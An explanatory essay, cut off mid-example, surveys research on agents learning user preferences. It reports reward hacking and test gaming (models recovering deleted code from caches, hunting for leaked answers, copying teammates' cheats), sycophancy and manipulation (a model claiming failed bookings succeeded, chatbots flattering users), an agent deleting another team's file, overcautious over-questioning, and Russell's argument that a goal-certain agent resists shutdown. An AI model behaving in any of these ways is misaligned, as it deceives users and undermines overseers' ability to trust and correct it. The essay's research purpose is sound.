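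A benchmark that measured only task success would have missed most of this benefit. Giving the agent every note produced the lowest success rate in the table, so remembering more is not always better. The agents sometimes became overcautious, or tried to satisfy so many preferences that their answers lost focus.

It is unclear why the user vector helps so much. The long-term vectors had an average length of only 0.0033 after 60 sessions, so unless the notes' vectors are very long, the long-term part of the bonus can reorder only notes that are almost tied. Yet timeouts fell from 44.3% to 26.4% when the system added user vectors to relevance scores. In a smaller test with a stronger language model, versions with just the long-term or short-term vector had success rates between those of the full system and the version with neither.

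### Preferences that appear during the task

So far, the users knew what they wanted before the agent began. *ACCORD* (2026) introduces a benchmark for cases where this isn't so. An agent shops online or books travel for a simulated user whose preferences are of four kinds:

- **Unstated but firm:** the user needs a certain shoe size but doesn't mention it unless the agent asks.
- **Unstated but flexible:** the user would like a product without genetically modified ingredients but would be partly satisfied with another.
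- **Unachievable:** the user wants an upgrade for under $150, but none exists, and would settle for one under $200.
- **Triggered:** the user has never heard of running shoes with carbon-fibre plates, but wants them once the agent mentions a pair.

With ordinary instructions, four of the five models produced a purchase or a full set of bookings in more than 90% of cases. But every model satisfied all the preferences in fewer than 30% of cases. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 93% of the shopping tasks and satisfied every preference in 25.7%. It completed all the travel tasks and satisfied every preference in 21%.

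These figures are low partly because each task had several preferences, so an agent could satisfy most of them on average and still rarely satisfy them all. The shopping tasks had about five each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an average of 0.764 per preference. If its misses were independent, it would satisfy all of them about 27% of the time, which is close to the actual result.

Its scores varied greatly between the kinds of preference:

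| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated but firm | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unstated but flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Triggered preferences are hard because the user can't express them until the agent has revealed the right information. A general question such as "Is there anything else you want?" won't help. In the courier example, a dispatcher might have no view about vehicles until the agent mentions that one van is refrigerated. Comparisons of past deliveries wouldn't contain this preference if none of those deliveries had used that van.

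One possible remedy is to make the agent think about its uncertainty. The researchers told the models to declare before each step whether they had an unresolved question about the user's preferences. This made little difference to the stronger models, but the two weaker ones often asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. On travel tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate fell from 100% to 57%, and the older Llama 3.1's fell from 95.7% to 22.5%.

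These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The researchers conclude that agents need training for this kind of collaboration, not just better prompts. Sun and colleagues' results make that plausible, but their users had fixed preferences, so the conclusion remains untested for triggered preferences.

### How far to trust simulated users

The maintainers who reviewed code, the Epoch staff who graded work, and the 33 programmers were real people. Language models played the users in the rest of these experiments, including all of Sun and colleagues' training. Simulated users make large experiments practical. Hao and colleagues ran 3,600 sessions for each method, and reinforcement learning can require even more.

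The simulated users have clear preferences already stated in words. In *ACCORD*, they follow strict rules about when to reveal each preference, and a second check by a language model catches replies that break the rules. Real users may volunteer a preference early, contradict themselves or give up. They may also dislike a result without being able to explain why, which is one of the main reasons to learn preferences from comparisons. Hao and colleagues add that simulated users may be unrealistically patient, which matters greatly in a study of user effort.

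The choice of simulator can also change the results. When Sun and colleagues tested their trained agent with five language models as the user, success on the programming task ranged only from 54.7 to 58.1, but the low-effort score ranged from 74.9 to 89.5 and the preference score from 83.3 to 95.9. They consider this variation small, but it is still a reason to trust measurements of success more than those of preferences, which depend more on which model simulates the user.

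Developers with a live product can avoid this problem by training on real users' responses, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor do. Researchers can use a cheaper compromise, training with simulated users and testing with people, as Sun and colleagues did. Ideally, the tests with people would include the agent trained on success alone.

### The missing measure of waiting

None of these studies measures how much users mind waiting, though several measure something close to it. Hao and colleagues measure effort by counting the words a user has to write, so an agent would score very well if its user wrote one sentence and then waited an hour. *ACCORD* limits agents to 50 actions and 20 turns of conversation, but the researchers chose those limits, and an agent gains nothing by finishing early.

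Some developers report time alongside success. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, at about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra is faster and more successful, so a user who cares only about speed and success doesn't have to choose between them.

Suppose instead that the more successful agent were the slower one, scoring 72.6% at 75 minutes against 65.7% at 40. If the scores are treated as chances of success, the slower agent would be 6.9 percentage points more likely to succeed but take 35 minutes longer, a gain of about 12 points per extra hour. Someone who needs a form filled in before an office closes would probably choose the faster agent, while someone who leaves the agent running overnight would choose the slower one. To train an agent to make that choice, researchers would need to vary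 the wait and ask people which result they preferred.

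## How does each objective go wrong when an agent optimises it hard?

A courier company might count a parcel as delivered when someone scans its barcode at the clinic. This works as long as couriers only scan parcels they are handing over. But a courier agent rewarded for each scan may, with enough practice, learn to scan a photograph of the barcode instead of delivering the parcel. This is reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as meeting a task's checks while going against its intent. An agent that learns from dispatchers' ratings can fail similarly, by learning to get good ratings for bad deliveries.

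### Passing the tests without doing the work

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives two examples from training Composer, the company's coding model. To create a training task, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it. The reward depended on whether the program passed its tests. In one task, Composer found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface.

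The exercise was meant to teach Composer to write the feature, but the tests gave full marks for recovering it from traces of the old version. The rebuilt code may have worked well, and looking for such traces might be sensible on a real job. Cursor's engineers found the shortcuts with automated monitoring tools, since the scores didn't reveal them.

Removing shortcuts doesn't stop models from looking for them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models unseen coding problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it. Some looked through the project's history, then its version-control files, then the whole disk for a newer copy of the program or hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems.

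Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a model finds a leaked answer in 1% of its training attempts. If it solves an easy problem honestly half the time, 50 out of every 51 passes are honest. If it solves a hard problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts, 10 out of every 11 passes come from the leak. Rewarding passes therefore mostly reinforces honest work on the easy problem and use of the leak on the hard one. Gui similarly regards the behaviour as a shortcut that models learned from training environments with leaked answers.

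Rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests in which the safety firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

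### Cheating that spreads

A model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed that test, or stop and report the problem.

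Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents saw that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it.

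When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same cheat less often when the label was different. The second is that they learn a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied even a rejected cheat.

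Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheating agent in each network. Every agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. After three rounds, the share of agents that cheated reached 30% where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of warned agents still cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

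It is less clear how long the habit lasts. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in real teams. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

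### Learning what earns good feedback

Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training an earlier version of Composer on the behaviour of real users. It reports that the company could turn users' responses into rewards, update the model and release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

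Composer also learned two hacks, one of which was to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. The training system originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded attempt scores 0, an invalid call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

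The other hack was asking needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that Composer was editing less and less.

Both hacks exploited rules that engineers had written to turn users' behaviour into a reward. Neither involved fooling a user, so they have more in common with passing a faulty test than with flattery.

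Meta's experiment with its chatbot is a clearer case of an agent learning to please. Users could leave a heart on a response, but did so for only about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

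| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight it sometimes did so in every message, even when the user was still talking.

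OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several changes were released at once, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

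Earlier simulations had produced much worse behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about harmful desires, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

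Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some tasks but backfired in the booking task, where the model stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected such problems and gave the simulated users exploitable reactions, so the experiments show that training can produce these behaviours but don't measure how often it does.

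### Why a good measure goes bad

A measure that is reliable for ordinary behaviour can stop being reliable once an agent optimises it. Before Meta trained any chatbot on hearts, its reward model predicted changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions with a correlation of 0.95. It also correctly predicted that training on hearts would produce more of them. But after that training, hearts were a less reliable sign of a good conversation.

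Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes a bad trait more common. As in DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where a smaller β means a weaker KL penalty. Let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that have the trait. If m₁ is the average multiplier for answers with the trait and m₀ the average for the rest, then

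share after training = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

The trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

For example, suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time. Agreeing earns a reward of 1.0 and correcting the mistake earns 0.6, which in the Bradley–Terry model means raters choose the agreeable answer about 60% of the time. With the penalty weight β at 0.5, the trained policy agrees 36% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 93% of the time. The raters' bias is the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty lets training amplify it much more.

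Searching through more options has a similar effect, even without training, because it can make a planner more likely to choose a bad plan. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the objective and scores higher than every plan that doesn't. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of 10 random plans has about a 1% chance of choosing one that exploits the flaw, while a planner that picks from 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

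Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the scores that public reward models gave to 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 correct ones. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When a system generated several answers and returned the highest-scoring one, having more answers to choose from made it more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others.

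Since optimisation can push in either direction, its overall effect may be small. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the models had trained on example answers. This is good evidence against blaming preference training for all sycophancy. But the models trained on prepared sets of comparisons, so the result is weaker evidence about live ratings like those OpenAI added.

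The same mechanism applies to tests and to feedback, but the failures differ in important ways.

| | Written goal | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent exploits | A gap in the test | What makes people approve |
| Typical failure | Recovering a deleted answer | Agreeing with a mistake |
| Can it vary by user? | Usually not | Yes |
| Main repair | A better test | Better-informed or later judgements |

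A faulty test is usually easier to repair than a faulty user rating. Engineers can correct the test and rerun it on all the agent's earlier work. They can't do the same with a thumbs-up, because the user may have forgotten the conversation or may still believe a false answer.

### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are harder to get away with when real users provide the feedback. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are less forgiving because they have work to do. Engineers can then treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve the training system.

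This is plausible for harms that users can see. If Composer's code doesn't run, the programmer will probably complain or delete it. But Cursor's own examples only partly support the argument. A single unnecessary question looks much like a useful one, so users had little reason to object, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

Users are much less help in catching harm that feels good or stays hidden. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trial users liked it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict in their lives. Participants rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model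 again, although talking to it had made them less inclined towards helpful social behaviour.

Real conversations show the difference between visible and hidden harms more directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations where users had rated a response, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms received a thumbs-up more often than usual.

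When there was evidence of actual harm, the ratings depended on whether users had noticed it. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and those conversations received fewer thumbs-ups than usual. Others adopted false beliefs and acted on them, mostly without realising anything was wrong, and those conversations received more thumbs-ups than usual. The numbers are approximate because Sharma and colleagues relied on automated classification and on users who chose to leave ratings.

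A clinic will complain about a late parcel, but a vaccine that got too warm in the van may look exactly like a good one. If the courier can save time by switching off the cooling, clinics may give it better ratings for doing so. Asking more clinics wouldn't reveal the damage, but a temperature logger in the box would.

Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but it is uncertain whether the reward does capture what users want. This is even harder to judge when the agent can change what users want, which is also an ethical problem.

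### Taking out the reward model

Both kinds of failure can occur without a reward model. Composer 2.5's tests were ordinary programs, not learned scorers. Williams and colleagues trained their models directly on ratings, using a method related to DPO that doesn't fit a separate reward model. They expect other training methods to produce manipulation too, because its root cause is imperfect feedback.

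Dropping the reward model removes one source of error. A reward model can misjudge unfamiliar answers, and a policy trained against it can learn to produce the answers it overrates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that DPO avoids this because it never uses a reward model to score new answers. In that paper's tests, DPO outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning method that had badly over-optimised its reward model.

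But DPO has its own form of over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, the quality of their summaries usually rose and then fell, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the penalty for moving away was weak, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The curve roughly followed

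win rate = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Earlier researchers had used the same formula for policies that over-optimised a reward model. One of the other two methods, IPO, was less prone to the problem, and its largest model showed little or no decline.

The fall in quality can be easy to miss, since He and colleagues found that a model trained with DPO kept getting better at predicting people's choices while its answers got worse. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) warns that the policy can end up worse than the model it started from.

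Even under ideal conditions, DPO would only match the two-stage method, so it would learn the same bias towards agreement from its raters. A separate reward model makes this bias easier to find before it affects the policy. Engineers can test the model on pairs of answers, one that agrees with the user and one that is correct, as Shapira and colleagues did. If the agreeing answers score too high, engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a mistake. This requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

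## Are the preferences users express the right thing to learn?

A shopper asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. The shop has three sets in stock, and none of them is 8K. The chatbot claims that two of them are, so the shopper buys one and gives the conversation five stars. Suppose the shopper is also behind on the rent. "User preference" could then mean four different things:

| Meaning | In this case |
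|---|---|
| The feedback the user gave | Five stars |
| The choice the user made | Buy this television |
| The judgement the user would reach on reflection | Hold out for one that really is 8K |
| What is good for the user | Pay the rent first |

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws similar distinctions between instructions, intentions, preferences revealed by behaviour, ideal preferences and interests.

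The false 8K claim comes from an experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models as shopping assistants, with a larger language model playing the customer. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something without the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $2,000 when a suitable set cost $1,000 therefore scored 0.5. When the assistant learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, the ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero.

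The remedy was to simulate what happened after the purchase and show the rater the result before asking for a rating. True utility then rose during training and ended above zero. The simulation helped both with a reward model and with DPO. It brings the feedback closer to the shopper's judgement on reflection, but it wouldn't reveal the unpaid rent, because this measure of utility covers only the requested feature and the price.

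### The case against preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even when an agent learns them accurately. The paper rejects four assumptions.

One assumption is that preferences adequately represent what people value. A preference only orders two options and leaves out the reasons people used to form it, which is why the dispatchers' choices were consistent with both a liking for the main road and a liking for punctuality. Some values also can't be compared on a common scale. For example, someone may have no preference between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom, yet not consider the two equally good. This violates completeness, one of the conditions for having a utility function.

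Another assumption is that a rational agent must close such gaps, usually on the grounds that an agent with gaps can be exploited. Call staying in the democracy A and leaving B, and let A− be staying with a slightly lower income. The person has no preference between B and either of the others, so they might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than they started. They can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up A, they would refuse A−. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that expected utility theory doesn't explain which preferences are worth satisfying.

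They also deny that serving one person means matching that person's preferences. Preferences change over time, vary with context, depend on other people, and can adapt to bad circumstances, as when someone stops wanting what they can't get. The comparisons used in training are narrower still, because a rater who judges which response follows the instructions better is applying a standard and may not personally want either response.

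The last assumption is that serving many people means adding up their preferences. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are a fair measure of enjoyment, but a poor guide to whether the chatbot should generate the stories, because that also depends on the copyright owners' claims.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore conclude that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. Under this approach, preferences are evidence about people's values. A good general assistant, for example, would help someone understand a hard choice without steering them towards an answer, and would refuse to harm others on a user's behalf. The courier's norms might include keeping vaccines cold and warning the dispatcher when a plan puts the parcel at risk.

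This argument is stronger against treating preferences as the whole objective than against learning them at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be adequate for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people readily trade time against comfort. The courier's job is similar. A norm about cold storage doesn't determine how much risk to accept to save an hour, so the courier still has to learn this from the dispatcher.

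*Position* (2026) objects that if the parties to a negotiation hold bad values, the norms they agree on may reflect those values. The parties may also fail to agree, in which case Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically accept. But whoever works out those norms gains much of the power that the negotiation was supposed to share.

### When the agent can change what the user wants

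For a planner that predicts how users will react, the easiest way to satisfy them may be to change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this by giving the user a separate reward function for each state of mind, which the agent's actions can change.

In one of their cases, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores each showing at −100 as he is now, but would score it at +100 once converted. If showing nothing scores 0, the totals over three steps are as follows.

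| Who judges | Show theories every time | Show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the start | −300 | 0 |

An agent that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, while one that maximises his final verdict will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual training of language models resembles the second agent, because raters judge a response after it has affected them.

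Letting the original Bob decide seems safer, and here it gives the right answer. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist at the start, the same rule would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to change his mind. The rule doesn't even guarantee that the agent leaves the user's preferences alone. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he was.

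Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable solution either. A two-step limit removes the gain from converting Bob, but a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which one that plans further ahead would reject because it loses users' trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the user considers it at least as good as the agent doing nothing. This rules out the conspiracy theories for Bob, but in many other cases it rules out everything except doing nothing. It would probably stop a tutor from changing a pupil's taste in books if the pupil disliked the new books beforehand, even if the pupil would be grateful afterwards.

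The formal model doesn't determine which version of Bob should have authority. If we keep all the numbers but replace the conspiracy theories with something worthwhile, the conversion may look like an education. These are toy cases, and they assume that the designers know every version of the user's reward function. That assumption strengthens the conclusion, because even complete knowledge of what each Bob wants doesn't settle which one to serve.

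Removing the reward model doesn't keep the learned preferences up to date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that two-stage training and DPO both fix these preferences when the data is collected, so the deployed model doesn't follow later changes in what users want. Collecting new feedback updates the preferences, but that feedback also reflects any influence the agent has had on users since the previous collection. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want.

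### Preferences that don't exist yet

Sometimes there is no earlier preference to protect, as with the triggered preferences in *ACCORD*. A first-time hiker shopping for boots may never have heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

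- **Search features**, such as price, which a user can state when asked.
- **Experience features**, such as the style of a neckline, which a user can judge only after seeing examples.
- **Credence features**, such as the difference between two fabrics, which a user can judge only after an explanation.

The same feature can be of different kinds for different people. To check this, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study counted any written answer as a preference, so it doesn't show whether people would have stood by those answers a week later.

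The CoShop benchmark tests whether agents give this kind of help. Each of its 300 simulated users is based on a real person's history with clothes, films or books, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. In the clothing tasks, users begin with opinions on about 4 of 37 features. They form an opinion on another feature only when the agent asks about it, shows it or explains it in the way that feature requires. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent recommends five items, and the user picks one using only the opinions formed so far. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target.

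When they had to help users form their preferences, none of the five models tested succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three domains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 27.6% in this setting, compared with 94.3% when it received all the user's preferences at the start. Even with clothes, the easiest domain, the best model at developing preferences covered only 54% of the relevant features. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference and 27.7% when they couldn't.

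The models asked plenty of questions, but none explained technical features. One in five of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already made clear. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. So part of the failure came from poor communication, which should be fixable, and newer models may already do better. Access to the user's past ratings didn't help the two models tested with it.

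Saracay and colleagues also found that users with complete information picked the target more often than the agents made it their top recommendation. This is a good reason to inform users and leave the final choice to them.

However, the benchmark avoids the hardest part of the problem, because every user has a target from the start and never changes an opinion once it has formed. The user is therefore discovering a fixed answer, and an agent that talks someone into the wrong boots in CoShop fails. A real hiker has no hidden target, so an agent that explains only the features of the most expensive pair may create a preference for it. The explanations that Saracay and colleagues want can also influence users, and the benchmark can't show when an explanation is steering the user rather than helping.

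### Watching someone who is still learning

People also form preferences by trying things, so their early choices can mislead an observer. Someone who samples every genre of film before settling on thrillers didn't want all those genres equally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such choices, which depends on how the viewer learns. The observer sees only which films the viewer picks, not how good the viewer finds them.

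Suppose first that all we know is that the viewer's average regret (the shortfall from the best choice) shrinks towards zero. Then the observer can find the viewer's favourite by a very simple rule: assume that the latest choice is the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the viewer's total regret after T choices is at most f(T), the observer's is at most

1 + f(T)

For example, if f(T) is √T, then after 10,000 films the observer's average regret is at most about 0.01.

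But the observer can't learn how much better the favourite is. A viewer who watches only thrillers might value them at 1 and everything else at 0, or might like all genres equally and have no reason to switch. Both explanations fit every choice, however many the observer sees. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method, the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of choices in the worst case.

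The observer can do better if the viewer makes mistakes in a regular way. Suppose the chance of choosing a genre is proportional to e^(β × estimated reward), where β measures how consistently the viewer picks the better option, and the viewer's estimates approach the truth. The observer can then count choices and calculate

reward of thrillers − reward of comedies = (1/β) × ln(thrillers watched / comedies watched)

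With β = 1, a viewer who chooses thrillers over comedies 73% of the time values thrillers about 1 point more. If the first 10 films were split evenly and the next 90 followed this pattern, the estimate would be about 0.9, and it would approach 1 as the early films became a smaller share of the total. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the viewer learns fast enough, the observer's total error probably grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average error shrinks towards zero. They conjecture but do not prove similar guarantees for identifying this viewer's favourite and predicting their choices.

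An occasional bad choice is therefore more informative than a perfect record. Inferring the gap also requires knowing β. If β were 2, the same choices would imply a gap of only half a point.

A planner most needs to know the preferences that can't be learned from a user's usual choices. A dispatcher who always sends vaccines in the refrigerated van has shown which van is best, but not how many hours of delay the refrigeration is worth. The planner needs that number when the refrigerated van is out for repairs. To learn it, the planner would have to ask the dispatcher or observe the dispatcher choosing between less familiar options.

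### Somebody still has to choose

A designer who writes down a goal instead of learning users' preferences is still relying on someone's preferences, usually their own. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that an artificial agent will pursue some objective in any case. If the agent doesn't learn its objective from users, whoever builds the system chooses it, as the designers of Google Maps did when they assumed that everyone wanted the fastest route.

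Learning doesn't remove the designer's choice either. Gabriel argues that developers who train on human behaviour must still decide whose behaviour to use and whether to leave out people who act badly. Data can't settle this, because what people do doesn't establish what they ought to do. Developers must also choose which of the four meanings of preference to use. CoShop, for instance, used past purchases and high ratings as the standard of success.

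A written goal gives users a commitment they can read and dispute. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. If the assistant has learned from her ratings, its answer will depend on which ratings went into training and how recent they were, and people may never have decided which of her two requests should prevail. A written rule could be "refuse fast food until Alice cancels this rule and a day has passed". Alice can see what she agreed to, object to the waiting period and change it. The rule makes the conflict between her requests visible, although the earlier one may still be wrong, since her health may have improved.

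The same applies when a rule affects people other than the user. A clinic that reads "a parcel counts as delivered when someone scans its barcode" can point out the flaw before any vaccine goes missing. For general-purpose models, *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes written charters that draw their principles from public deliberation and can change as people's views change.

People can read a goal without understanding its effects. Researchers could read every term in the self-driving reward functions they wrote, yet most of those functions scored a crash above staying parked. A right to object is also worth little unless somebody has to respond.

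People can challenge the courier's written notes in the same way, but only if they can see them. If the dispatcher's note makes an exception for vaccines but not for insulin, a clinic waiting for insulin can't object unless someone shows it the note.

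## Is an agent that learns preferences easier to correct than one with a fixed goal?

A clinic or dispatcher who objects to the courier's plan can change it only if the courier accepts the correction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that an agent certain of its goal has a reason to refuse it, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Switching the agent off lowers its chance of fetching the coffee, so a planner that maximises that chance will favour plans in which nobody can switch it off, even without a programmed survival instinct.

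Russell's remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about its objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists his three principles: the agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it doesn't know at first what they are, and human behaviour is its main source of information about them. Someone reaching for the off switch is evidence that the agent's plan was bad.

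An assistance game is a mathematical version of this idea. A person and an agent act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The agent starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very small assistance game. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

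Suppose the courier finds the clinic closed and could leave the parcel at the pharmacy next door. This is worth +4 if the dispatcher trusts the pharmacy and −5 if not, and the courier thinks there is a 60% chance of trust. Taking the parcel back to the depot is worth 0. The courier's options are then

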